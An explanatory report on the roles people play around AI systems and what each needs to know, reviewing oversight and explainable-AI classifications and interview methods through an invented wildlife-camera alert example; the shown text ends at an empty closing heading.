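# Who is in the loop? Organisers, error reviewers, daily users, engineers and data labellers of AI systems, and what each needs to know

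## What does it mean to be in the loop, and why does a person's role matter?

The term *human in the loop* commonly refers to a person who takes part in running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It can mean a doctor who must approve a computer's suggestion before it takes effect, or a worker who labels photographs from which a program will later learn. The information that would help the doctor is of little use to the labeller. Anyone who wants to keep people usefully involved in an AI system therefore has to ask which people to involve, what they will do, and what they need to know.

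Most current AI systems contain a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Work on such a system follows a cycle. A *data labeller* provides the labels, ratings or corrections that others use to train or test the model. An *engineer* builds, tests, monitors or changes the model and the software around it. Once the system is in service, a *daily user* works with its outputs as part of another job, such as nursing or patrolling a nature reserve. An *error reviewer* checks the outputs, live or afterwards, to find mistakes and report or correct them. The corrections may then go back to the engineer, who changes the model, often with the help of new labels. An *organiser* decides how people use the system, assigns the human work around it and is accountable for the result, and so is involved at every stage. Others use the system's output about an *affected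 person*, who usually never uses the system themselves.

These roles describe the work people do rather than their job titles, and one person may well hold several of them. Published classifications of the people around AI group them differently.

Wildlife cameras are a fairly concrete example of the cycle. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Wildlife Conservation* (2024) describes how the makers of a platform called Conservation AI trained models on camera-trap pictures, used them to detect animals, people and cars in new pictures, and kept adapting them. That platform has since closed. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a replacement, Trap Tracker RT, which emails an alert when a chosen species appears. A conservation group runs this software on its own computer and takes on responsibilities that a central host used to have, so a project coordinator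 may end up doing part of an engineer's job.

### Gates and switches

Used loosely, "human in the loop" covers nearly everyone in this cycle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the term to any approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. It traces the phrase to three older traditions. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, human responses were used for further training.

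"Human in the loop" is a broad term, and Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) complain in *Preposition Salad* that inconsistent use makes it unclear what kind of oversight or collaboration people mean. In *Human-in-the-Loop or AI-in-the-Loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, because a human expert is in control and the AI supports her. They say this mislabelling leads evaluators to concentrate on the model and neglect the expert's part in the result.

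One popular way to clarify the phrase "in the loop" is to vary the preposition. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the field usually says that a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think these spatial terms obscure more than they reveal, and ask instead what would happen if the person did nothing.

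A person is in the loop if a process cannot produce any output without her contribution. Baum and Laux call this role *constitutive*. A person is on the loop, in a *corrective* role, if the process produces outputs by default but she can, from outside it, prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. An older scale of automation levels shows why this distinction matters. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it allows the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. If the operator falls asleep, the level 5 system does nothing, while the level 6 system acts.

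So a compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if she clicks "approve" mechanically. Baum and Laux don't count such a click as *human oversight*, the assigned work of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. They define an overseer as someone with the preparation and the position to monitor consciously and to reduce the risks substantially by intervening. A routine approver may have neither. The same person can be both approver and overseer, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) push users into this double role by asking for their approval along the way. Baum and Laux consider the combination permissible but awkward, since the person is checking a process that she is also helping to run.

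A person's role depends on which process we are considering. In an alert system of the kind Fergus describes, the alert goes out whether or not any ranger is awake, so the ranger is not a gate for the alert. She is a gate for the patrol if it sets off only after she has read the message. At Project PARC in Kenya, Fergus reports, an email announcing an elephant triggers the opening of a valve that supplies water to a well the project shares with the local community. Apparently nobody has to approve this. Anyone there who can shut the valve or change the settings is a switch, and the villagers who draw water from the well are affected persons.

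Corrections can come at three different times, including before and after an output takes effect. In *synchronous* correction, a person watches the system live and can step in before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux count even an overnight batch review as synchronous if the outputs go out only afterwards, because the definition doesn't depend on elapsed time. In *asynchronous* correction, a person goes through logs or audits when it is too late to change the decisions in them, and tries to improve future ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's chats in this way and could not see what their corrections changed.

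*Anticipatory* correction happens before the system acts. Nobody can intervene in a car's emergency braking while it is under way, but someone can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are. Similarly, each project using the camera software chooses which species should raise an alert and the minimum confidence for each, which is 0.50 by default. Baum and Laux add the condition that people can revise the limits in light of how the system behaves; otherwise, setting them is ordinary design.

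People also move between these positions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent work for long stretches without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had changed from gates to switches. People who no longer have to approve each step need another way to notice when one has gone wrong.

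Baum and Laux also distinguish a person's causal position from how she forms her judgement. She may reach it independently and take the system's output into account, which they call *complementary*, or she may reason using the system's picture of the situation, which they call *hybrid*. Their example of the hybrid kind is an intensive-care clinician whose sense of danger has gradually come to resemble the model that sends her alerts. She can still override the model, but she is probably a weaker check on it than a colleague who learned to assess patients without it.

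The taxonomy covers only systems in operation, so a labeller who finished work before launch has no obvious place in it, although the loose usage would put that labeller in the loop. It also describes only the positions people hold. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a person in the right position still needs the capacity, authority and information to use it.

### What people ask for, what they use and what would help

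In this report, an *information need* is something a person must know to do their part of the work, whether or not they ask for it. The idea comes from library and information science. In his 1981 essay *On User Studies and Information Needs*, Wilson found the term so troublesome that he thought it might be better to drop it. He also traced these needs to the roles people fill, and wrote that at work they come mainly from particular tasks, planning and decisions. That is a good reason to start with people's jobs when asking what those around an AI system need to know.

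Much of the trouble comes from treating requests as needs. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor interviewed librarians who had learned to distrust the opening question. He distinguished four levels: a need the person cannot yet express, a conscious but vague sense of it, a clear statement of the question, and the question reworded to fit what the files can provide. People tend to open with the last. One inquirer wanted to verify that a certain place existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Similarly, a ranger who asks for a bigger confidence score on the screen may need help telling which alerts deserve a two-hour drive.

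Use is easier to measure than need because a computer can log it. In *Draft definitions*, Line (1974) objected that studies supposedly about needs had in fact examined uses or demands. A log of opened pages covers only the pages that somebody provided, so it can't show that a helpful page was missing.

Establishing what would improve the work is harder, and researchers disagree about whether to call it a need. Byström and Kumpulainen (2020), in *Vertical and Horizontal Relationships amongst Task-Based Information Needs*, define a need as a more or less clearly identified piece of information that someone expects to help them towards a goal. On this view, needs change as the work proceeds and differ from the requirements of the task. People may collect information they considered necessary and then never use it. Other scholars treat a need as fixed and existing before the person discovers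 it.

The fluid view seems more realistic for understanding how someone works. It is less suited to judging whether a person can catch an AI system's mistakes, because that person may lack a fact without knowing it exists. The stricter sense is therefore the useful one here, but applying it takes more than interviews. An interview can show what people say they want, and perhaps what they use, but to learn whether a piece of information improves the work, somebody has to supply it and measure the result.

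### An invented camera system

This example is invented, but systems like those Fergus describes do the same kind of work. A charity protects a rare animal on a large reserve. Its cameras take 10,000 pictures, 200 of which show the animal, and a model screens all 10,000.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Animal in the picture | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No such animal | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
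| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The 490 pictures that the system flags wrongly are *false alarms*, and the 20 that it should have flagged but didn't are *misses*. Only 180 of the 670 alerts, or 27%, are right, even though the system catches 90% of the animals and wrongly flags only 5% of the other pictures. This is because the other pictures greatly outnumber the 200 it should flag.

The ranger, a daily user, receives the alerts. Nearly three out of four are wrong, so the system looks poor to her. She doesn't see the 9,310 pictures for which it correctly sent no alert, or the 20 animals it missed. In Fergus's words, "an animal that is missed raises no alert at all". This happened in a bench test of an early version of Trap Tracker RT. It read a slow upload one second after the transfer began, found no animal and sent nothing, so a ranger would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

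The error reviewer opens all 670 alerts and sorts them into 180 good ones and 490 false alarms. The reviewer can work out the 27% from these counts, but not the 90%, because that also depends on the 20 misses. The misses are among the 9,330 pictures that raised no alert, about one in every 470, and the reviewer will not see them unless somebody also samples those pictures.

The data labeller sees only pictures. She marks whether the animal is present in each one but does not learn whether the picture raised an alert, whether a ranger drove out or what the ranger found.

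The engineer has test scores, which can be accurate and still give a misleading impression of how often alerts are right on the reserve. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 pictures with the animal and 1,000 without. At the same rates, the model flags 900 of the pictures with the animal and 50 of those without, so 95% of its alerts are right. The model is the same, but the animal is far more common in the test set than in the field. Tests can also reveal missed animals, which alerts cannot. When Fergus ran four openly available models on 31,131 animal pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, two of them found no animal in about a quarter of the images. Two Kenyan projects were using one of those two models for live alerts. The test pictures did not come from those projects' cameras, so their own miss rate may be better or worse, but they could not tell which from their alerts.

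The charity's coordinator, who is the organiser, sees workload and complaints. She hears from rangers about the 490 wasted alerts but not about the 20 missed animals, because nobody knows they were there. She therefore has reason to raise the confidence required for an alert. This would probably reduce the false alarms, and with them the complaints, even though it could not reduce the misses and might well add to them.

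Some of these differences come from expertise. The ranger knows the reserve and the engineer knows statistics. Training could narrow that gap but not close it, because the five people also see different things. An engineer who took over the ranger's job, with only the alerts on her phone, could not count the system's misses either.

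## How have researchers classified the people around an AI system?

Most published classifications of the people around an AI system come from research on *explainable AI*, which tries to make a system's workings or outputs understandable to people. Researchers in this field developed many techniques for explaining models, often without saying who the explanations were for, and some began to classify the possible recipients. Because these classifications start from explanations, they describe the people who might ask for one fairly well, but are weaker on people who do other work around the system.

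### By community and by function

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, divide people by community and by each community's motive for asking "why?". They trace the problem of explaining AI systems back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with human-written rules and could list the steps behind an answer. Developers wanted this list for testing and users wanted it as grounds for trust, but developers often found it hard to interpret and most users understood little of it.

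Preece and colleagues identify four communities. *Developers* build AI applications and want explanations for testing and debugging. *Theorists* want to understand how models work in general, particularly neural networks. *Ethicists*, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and that somebody is accountable for it. *Users* want help deciding whether to act on an output, or justifying what they did.

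On this account, developers and theorists lean towards *verification* (checking that the system is built right), while users and ethicists lean towards *validation* (checking that it is the right system to build). The researchers admit that they may be overgeneralising, but the distinction is useful. For example, the camera charity's engineer may verify that the model does well on test pictures while the ranger finds that most of its alerts are useless to her.

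The "users" community is very broad. Preece and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that uses AI to decide whether to sell someone a policy and at what price. They count the employees who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients all as users, although these people have different powers and sometimes opposed interests. Preece and colleagues also observe that the other three communities write most of the literature on explanation and that users generally don't contribute to it.

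The same five researchers had already published a finer classification that year. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, identify six roles by what someone does in relation to one particular system:

- *Creators* design, build, train, document or maintain it.
- *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- *Executors* make decisions informed by those outputs.
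- *Decision-subjects* are the people whom the decisions affect.
- *Data-subjects* are the people whose personal data helped to train it.
- *Examiners* audit or investigate it.

One of the six scenarios that Tomsett and colleagues work through is a loan application. A lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The creators are the lender's own developers or an outside company. The operator is the customer-facing employee who enters the applicant's details, receives the result and tells her the outcome. The executors are the senior staff who decided beforehand how the lender would act on the model's output, since the employee only communicates a decision that they have, in effect, already made. The applicant is the decision-subject, and earlier applicants whose records were used to train the model are data-subjects. Financial regulators and the ombudsman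 are the examiners (the paper prints "executors" here, evidently by mistake).

Each of these people wants to understand something different. The creators want to know enough about the model to improve it, and the operator needs to be sure he is giving it the right information. The applicant may want to challenge the decision or find out how to get a lower risk score next time. This last goal can conflict with the lender's interests, because an applicant who understands the model well may be able to game it.

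The data-subjects may want their records deleted, and the effect of deletion depends on the kind of model the lender uses. A neural network behaves as before until somebody retrains it, but a nearest-neighbour model changes at once because it compares each new case directly with stored ones.

Such roles are not always easy to assign. In a scenario about a system that advises doctors, the researchers disagreed about who the executor was. The doctor chooses which treatments to propose and would have to answer for them to an examiner, but the patient makes the final decision. If the patient is a child, the executor may be a parent.

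On the reserve, the ranger is an executor if she chooses which alerts are worth a drive. If the coordinator has ruled that a patrol must answer every alert, then by the logic of the loan example the coordinator is the executor and the ranger is only an operator. A better explanation on the ranger's phone would then change very little, since she has no choice to make. The best argument for classifying people by function is probably that it directs attention to who makes the decision.

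### By interest and by expertise

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from what people want and distinguish five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Users, such as doctors, judges and loan officers, take a system's recommendations into account. Deployers, such as a hospital manager who introduces a diagnosis tool, decide where to use a system. Regulators set the legal and ethical rules and monitor both the system and everyone else involved.

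From more than 100 publications the researchers drew up a list of 29 *desiderata*, the things that people want from a system, and matched each to the classes most likely to want it. They discuss two for each class:

| Class | Two things its members want |
|---|---|
| Users | A usable system; the right amount of trust in it |
| Developers | To check that it works as intended; better performance |
| Affected parties | Fairness; morally acceptable decisions |
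| Deployers | Acceptance by the people who use it; compliance with the law |
| Regulators | Trustworthy systems; a way to establish who is accountable |

A separate class for deployers improves on the two 2018 schemes because it gives organisers their own category. It also shows a possible conflict between deployers and users. According to Langer and colleagues, deployers' main fear about acceptance is that users will reject a system that works properly. Users, however, need to trust a system only as far as it deserves. A coordinator who wants her rangers to accept the cameras therefore has a reason to prefer an explanation that reassures them, while the rangers would benefit more from one that shows them which alerts to doubt.

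The list is weaker evidence of what people want than its length suggests. Most of the publications behind it only claim that explanations would satisfy a particular wish, and a minority tested the claim. Where a publication did not say who held a wish, the researchers decided themselves, "mostly" by common sense. They also warn that they may have missed whole classes of people because they built on earlier work from computer science. The list is best read as a record of what researchers around 2020 believed people wanted.

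For every class, Langer and colleagues also distinguish between wanting a system to be fair and wanting to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can help someone tell, but somebody still has to change an unfair system to make it fair.

Later writers often use this classification, though not always in full. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) list four of the groups, leaving out regulators, and note that the grouping resembles the legal roles in the European Union's AI Act. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) gives all five.

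Researchers have also classified people by expertise. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) reviewed 226 papers and sorted the goals of explanation under three groups. *AI novices* use AI products but know little or nothing about machine learning. Explanations are meant to help them understand how a system works, rely on it appropriately, notice bias and learn what it does with their data. *Data experts*, who include data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine, want to inspect, choose and tune models. *AI experts* design the models and want to understand and debug them.

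The ranger is hard to place in this classification. She may know nothing about machine learning and a great deal about the animals, so she could count as a novice or as a data expert. Neither fits well, because her job doesn't involve tuning models and she has much more to contribute than "novice" implies. Mohseni and colleagues describe the separation as mainly an organisational convenience and say that goals overlap between groups.

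*Better Together?* (2024) still uses the label "novice" for most of the people who deal with AI systems in public institutions. It describes the established explanation techniques as tailored to experts, and argues that novices also need information those techniques leave out, such as the justification for a design choice. If that is right, simplifying an explanation designed for experts will not always give novices what they need.

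### Separating what people know from what they need

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) reject classifying people by a single label, whether for expertise or for role, and cite the schemes of Tomsett and Mohseni among their examples. They object that a role label combines what a person knows with what she needs. Researchers assume that creators need detailed debugging tools, but an auditor may want the same detail without having the same expertise. "Executor" covers both a doctor and a patient, who need very different explanations. People also change as they get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

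Researchers who classify people by expertise usually rank them from novice to expert. Suresh and colleagues object that this leaves out what people learn from experience and how knowledge carries over from one field to another. They cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for a basic introduction to AI but already understood, from working with other clinical technology, that a model's output would not be perfect. The practitioners could even suggest cases to test it on.

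Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge with a grid instead of labels. *Formal* knowledge is found in textbooks. *Instrumental* knowledge is knowing how to apply formal knowledge, learned through practice with tools. *Personal* knowledge comes from living or working somewhere and is hard to write down. Each kind can concern machine learning, the *data domain* (the subject of the data) or the *milieu* (the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system).

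The researchers tested whether the grid could describe existing work by applying it to 58 papers about explanation systems or their users. At least two of them coded each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The numbers in brackets show how many papers mentioned people with each kind of knowledge. A paper can count in several cells.

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
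| Machine learning | The mathematics of models and training (15) | Familiarity with toolkits and ready-made models (23) | Tricks of the trade (2) |
| Data domain | Theory of the subject, such as case law (19) | Working practice, such as a clinician's (17) | Memories of similar events (12) |
| Milieu | Theories of society, such as how discrimination in lending works (4) | Familiarity with everyday AI, such as virtual assistants (10) | Values and cultural knowledge (13) |

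The researchers give a good reason to include the milieu, even though it may seem remote from a question about a model. They would consider a bank's explanation of a refused loan incomplete if it described the model and its training data but left out the housing and lending policies that produced the disparities in that data.

Needs get a separate description on three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding a model and building trust in it, which 16 and 26 of the papers mentioned. Below them are seven objectives:

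| Objective | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---:|
| Debug or improve the model | 21 |
| Justify an action that its output influenced | 21 |
| Comply with standards or regulations | 17 |
| Work out how to act on its output | 13 |
| Learn about the subject | 10 |
| Contest a decision | 7 |
| Find out how the system uses one's data | 6 |

The bottom level contains five tasks that help people reach these objectives: judging whether a particular output is reliable (5 papers), detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour (8), finding out what information the model uses (6), seeing how different factors affect its output (11) and learning its strengths and limitations (5).

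A task can serve several objectives, and several tasks can serve the same objective. For example, someone who judges the reliability of many individual outputs may learn where the model is weak and so help to improve it. The charity's error reviewer does something close to this with her 670 alerts. Suresh and colleagues argue that debugging doesn't belong only to engineers, since people without technical training may be the first to notice a mistake that affects them.

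The researchers gathered the papers from keyword searches, citations and earlier surveys, and left out any that presented a technique without discussing who would use it. The counts therefore reflect the interests of researchers who were already thinking about users. Even among these papers, only five discussed judging whether a given output was reliable, which is the problem the ranger faces every day.

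The people who devised the categories also applied them, so it is less impressive that the categories fitted. The one exception was persuasion. Some papers described explanations meant to persuade the user, but Suresh and colleagues left this purpose out because a company imposes that need on the user. The choice is understandable, but it omits something an organiser may want.

The grid describes individuals much better than the labels do, but it does not show who should do what, and someone running a camera system still has to assign the work. Two people with identical knowledge can have quite different jobs, and the researchers deliberately avoid attaching objectives to jobs.

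### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about assigning work, and it starts from human oversight instead of explanation. It separates a *task layer*, in which people and an AI system do the work, from an *oversight layer*, in which designated and trained people oversee that work. A ranger who happens to notice several bad alerts is still in the task layer unless dealing with them is part of her job.

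The oversight layer often needs dividing further, and Gaube and colleagues propose at least three parts:

- *Real-time* overseers watch single outputs and can stop or change them before they cause harm.
- *Systemic* overseers look for patterns across many outputs, and may redesign or retrain the system or change the work around it.
- *Compliance* overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations.

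In their hospital example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who uses its suggestions to make a diagnosis belongs to the task layer. When she corrects an error in a report the software generated for a patient, she also acts as a real-time overseer. If she keeps seeing the same error, she can report it to someone with systemic responsibilities, such as a designer who watches for a gradual decline in the model's performance. A compliance officer may use patients' reports to require retraining.

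Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. In the camera example, information about the 20 missed animals was not available to the reviewer, so training the reviewer to concentrate harder on the alerts would not help.

Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. This is good evidence that documenting roles can expose a gap in how oversight is assigned on paper. The four cases don't show whether dividing oversight into layers reduces harm, which is the researchers' own standard of effectiveness.

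### Placing the five people

The table places the camera charity's five people according to the definitions above, though several of the placements are matters of judgement.

| Divided by | Ranger | Error reviewer | Data labeller | Engineer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | User | Unclear | Developer, at a stretch | Developer | User |
| Function | Operator, and executor if she chooses which alerts to answer | Examiner, if her work counts as an audit | Creator, at a stretch | Creator | Executor, if she sets the rules for patrols |
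| Interest | User | Unclear | Unclear | Developer | Deployer |
| Expertise | AI novice or data expert | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | AI expert | Probably AI novice |
| Knowledge | Instrumental and personal, about the reserve | Instrumental, about the animals | Instrumental, about the animals | Formal and instrumental, about machine learning | Personal, about the reserve and its community |
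| Layer | Task | Real-time or systemic oversight | None | Systemic oversight, if assigned | Organises both layers |

Engineers are easy to place in almost every classification, unsurprisingly, since so much of the literature comes from people who build systems. Error reviewers and data labellers are much harder to place.

Langer and colleagues' list of desiderata splits the reviewer's work between other people. Developers want to find and fix errors, users want to keep control of a system, and it is up to regulators to establish who is accountable. The reviewer finds errors but can't fix the model, and she isn't a user in the ordinary sense because she does not patrol.

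"Examiner" comes closer, but the examiners in Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios are mostly outsiders, such as regulators, defence lawyers and members of a tribunal, and several appear only after a complaint or an appeal. An employee of the charity who checks alerts every morning is a different kind of examiner. She has to get through hundreds of ordinary cases, whereas a tribunal studies one, so she needs different information.

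The oversight framework describes her role best, although her layer depends on when she works. If she checks alerts before they reach the rangers, she is a real-time overseer. If she sorts them at the end of the month, she still reviews single outputs, but too late to prevent a needless drive. Her counts are then useful mainly to whoever has systemic responsibility, and only if somebody passes them on.

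The labeller fits the classification even less well. Tomsett and colleagues count as creators any subject experts who provide knowledge to help train a system, and someone who identifies animals in photographs arguably does that. But they assume that creators want to understand the system so they can improve it, and this labeller never sees what it does. In that respect she is more like a data-subject, who typically sees no outputs and can learn about the system only from what its owners disclose about its data and workings. She isn't a data-subject, though, because the photographs contain none of her personal data.

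Langer and colleagues describe developers as people with high expertise about the system, which excludes the data labeller from that group. The grid describes what she knows better, because its data domain includes the knowledge needed to collect and organise training data. However, the closest of the seven objectives to her situation is finding out how a system uses one's data, and the sources behind that objective are concerned mainly with privacy. In the oversight framework, retraining is one of the main ways to intervene, but neither layer includes the person who supplies the new labels.

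Because of these gaps, a designer who used any of these lists to work out what each group needs would have little reason to consult a labeller.

### How often researchers name anyone

Classifying the people around an AI system is useful only if researchers say which of them a tool is for. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, counted how often researchers do this in work on automated fact-checking, where professional journalists are an obvious group of possible users.

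They took the 100 most cited papers from a running collection on the subject. Two of the researchers marked passages in the introductions, and sometimes the abstracts, that explained what a paper did and why. They recorded who would use the model's outputs, who would own the model and whose statements it would examine. They then combined these elements into one or more *narratives* per paper, which are accounts of how the work will do good. After a first round, they clarified their definitions and annotated everything again. Their agreement on the narratives reached 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

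Of the papers, 56% contained a narrative that the researchers considered vague. A typical example is that the model will identify misinformation, with no account of what will happen to it afterwards. Only 51% of the clear narratives included an intended user. For the three kinds of vague narrative, the figures were 7.1%, 6.7% and zero.

Owners, the nearest equivalent of an organiser, were even rarer, appearing in 10.2% of clear narratives and 2.8% of vague ones. The people whose statements the model would examine appeared more often, in 45% of clear narratives and 39% of vague ones. Among narratives in which the system would produce a justification for its verdict, just 6.25% discussed who would use it. A justification is an explanation, so one would expect these narratives to mention its intended reader.

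Some papers that seem to name no users may name them in a later section, which the annotators did not search. 22% of the papers proposed to automate fact-checking completely, and these may name no users because the proposed tool would not need a person to operate it. The figures cover only fact-checking papers published by 2023, so they can't show how often researchers on medical or wildlife systems name their users.

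Still, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found signs that the neglect affects what people build. Of the papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification, which in this field usually means labelling a claim with a verdict such as "true" or "false". Only 31% included a way to retrieve evidence, although good fact-checkers spend most of their effort finding evidence and explaining it to readers. The few researchers who had examined fact-checkers' concerns reported that fact-checking organisations wanted more than verdicts, because a verdict is of little use without help monitoring the media, spotting claims and finding evidence.

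## How does an interview study find out who needs to know what?

Researchers built most classifications of the people around AI by reading one another's papers. That is a reasonable way to list roles, but learning what rangers or labellers need eventually requires asking them. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes lists of user groups as a top-down approach, and user research on a particular application as its complement. Such research is still fairly scarce for oversight work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of the literature is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, and researchers are only beginning to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

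The usual method is a *semi-structured* interview, in which the interviewer has a list of questions but can follow up on the answers. Researchers call a study *formative* if they hold the interviews before designing a tool, to find out what its future users do and need.

### Choosing whom to interview

In *snowball* recruitment, people who are interviewed help find others to interview. A researcher studying the charity's camera system could start with the coordinator, who is the easiest person to find and can suggest a ranger, who can suggest someone else. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) began by interviewing six product managers to get a broad view. The researchers then interviewed 29 more people and encouraged them to pass on contacts. The 35 people came from 25 product teams at 10 companies. To reassure nervous contacts, the researchers promised not to link any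 finding to a person, team or company.

Snowballing reaches people an outsider would never find, but only through people who know each other. If the charity buys its labels from a contractor abroad, there may be nobody on the reserve who knows the labeller's name, and then the chain of introductions won't reach her.

It also matters whether researchers recruit people who have done a task or people whose job it is. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) draws on interviews with ten people in research roles, all of whom had labelled data and nine of whom had also managed labellers. They can describe labelling from experience, but probably not the position of someone who labels pictures for a living and has never met the client. Pyae (2026) used a diary of a customer-support chatbot and interviews with eight AI experts to study how organisations should structure human authority over AI. Experts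 may well know which checkpoints a system should have, but the people who staff those checkpoints might describe them differently.

### Writing the questions

An interview guide can favour some roles by including more questions for them. An undated guide from the data-science group DSSG, for interviews about how organisations govern AI, has 11 main questions specifically for deployers, 10 for leaders, 9 for developers and 8 for designers. It has two for the communities a system affects and one for end-users, about how they use the model's output to make a decision. Labellers and error reviewers have no questions of their own. Everyone also gets general questions about responsibilities, but the interviewer will still learn far more about the deployer's work than the end-user's.

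The wording of a study's materials can steer people too. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Their consent form mentioned that people sometimes call AI systems "black boxes" and that understanding a system helps to build trust in it. All but one participant then brought up trust. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, partly because the instructions had mentioned trust.

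Some interview questions use words that mean nothing to the person answering. At one labelling firm in Argentina, according to *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), only one of the labellers interviewed could relate the terms "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" to her work. Asking the others what they needed to know about AI would have produced no useful answers.

An interviewer can ask about a specific event, such as "What happened the last time you drove out for an alert?" This is much easier to answer than "What do you need to know about the system?", and the answer contains facts that the researcher can examine. For *fAIlureNotes* (2023), researchers spent the first 30 to 40 minutes of each interview with a designer on an application from the designer's own work. They then had the designer try out an image-recognition model and look for realistic pictures that would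 break it. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), researchers visited people at work for about an hour and a half and watched them demonstrate the AI system they used, including what they did with its output. A demonstration can reveal a workaround so familiar that the worker wouldn't think to mention it.

Interviewers can learn even more about what people lack by asking about failures. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021) collected cases in which data scientists, software engineers and operations staff had not shared information with each other. In one kind of case, a software engineer wrongly assumed that a model could use unprocessed operational data. Such failures are better evidence of a need than what people say they want to know, because the missing information had a consequence.

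But people can describe only the failures they noticed, so the ranger could report false alarms but not misses.

Researchers may also show people a mock-up. The interviews for *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (2022) first covered the task, the users and their questions, and then turned to feedback on possible explanation features. This order seems sensible, since someone who has already seen a feature is likely to ask for something like it. A mock-up helps people who can't name what is missing, but it limits the conversation to what the designer thought of. A ranger may also say she likes a screen that she has never used on a real alert.

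One remedy is to let people do the work before asking them what they need to know. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants spent 20 minutes checking an autonomous system's corrections for errors, then discussed their strategies and derived needs from them. Twenty minutes is much less than a working week, but it gives participants some experience to draw on besides their opinions.

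### Turning transcripts into needs

Researchers then analyse the transcripts, often by *thematic analysis*, in which they tag passages with short labels called codes and group the codes into themes. They choose the codes before reading in *deductive* coding and develop them while reading in *inductive* coding. *From Tool to Agent* coded complaints about unclear outputs as a need for explanation, and complaints about being unable to override an output as a matter of worker control.

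How researchers code an interview remark can determine what a designer later builds. Suppose the charity's ranger says she drove two hours for an alert and found a goat, and that nobody could tell her why. One reader may code this as a need to know why the model raised the alert, and another as a need to know how often alerts are right. A designer might respond to the first code by highlighting the part of the picture that triggered the alert, and to the second by providing a monthly tally of right and wrong alerts.

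Written rules reduce this problem. The mismatch study had its coders ask only which element of the system the missing information concerned. It included passages in which someone had made a wrong assumption about such an element, and excluded problems internal to software engineering, such as two engineers using different versions of a programming language. A third researcher consolidated the codes after each round. However, the researchers took their initial codes from examples in the slides they had sent to the interviewees beforehand. The slides may therefore have influenced both what people talked about and how the researchers sorted it, which would make the codes seem to fit better than they otherwise might.

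Many teams also compare coders. For *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025), two researchers coded several interviews independently and discussed their differences. Some teams put a number on the agreement, and a simple percentage can flatter them. Suppose two readers go through 100 passages and each tags ten as being about the reliability of alerts, but they choose the same passage only five times. They also agree that 85 passages are about something else, so they agree on 90 out of 100. Two people who tagged ten passages each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

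(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

Some teams don't have two people code every transcript. For *Angler* (2023), a study of machine-learning practitioners at Apple, the researchers agreed on a codebook and then each coded half of the transcripts. Because each transcript had only one reader, they couldn't discover disagreements at that stage. *Data Annotation as Measurement* used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers treat their own background as part of the analysis and don't aim for a high agreement score. Even perfect agreement shows only that two people read the ranger's remark in the same way, and she may have meant something else.

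### Roles fixed beforehand and roles found afterwards

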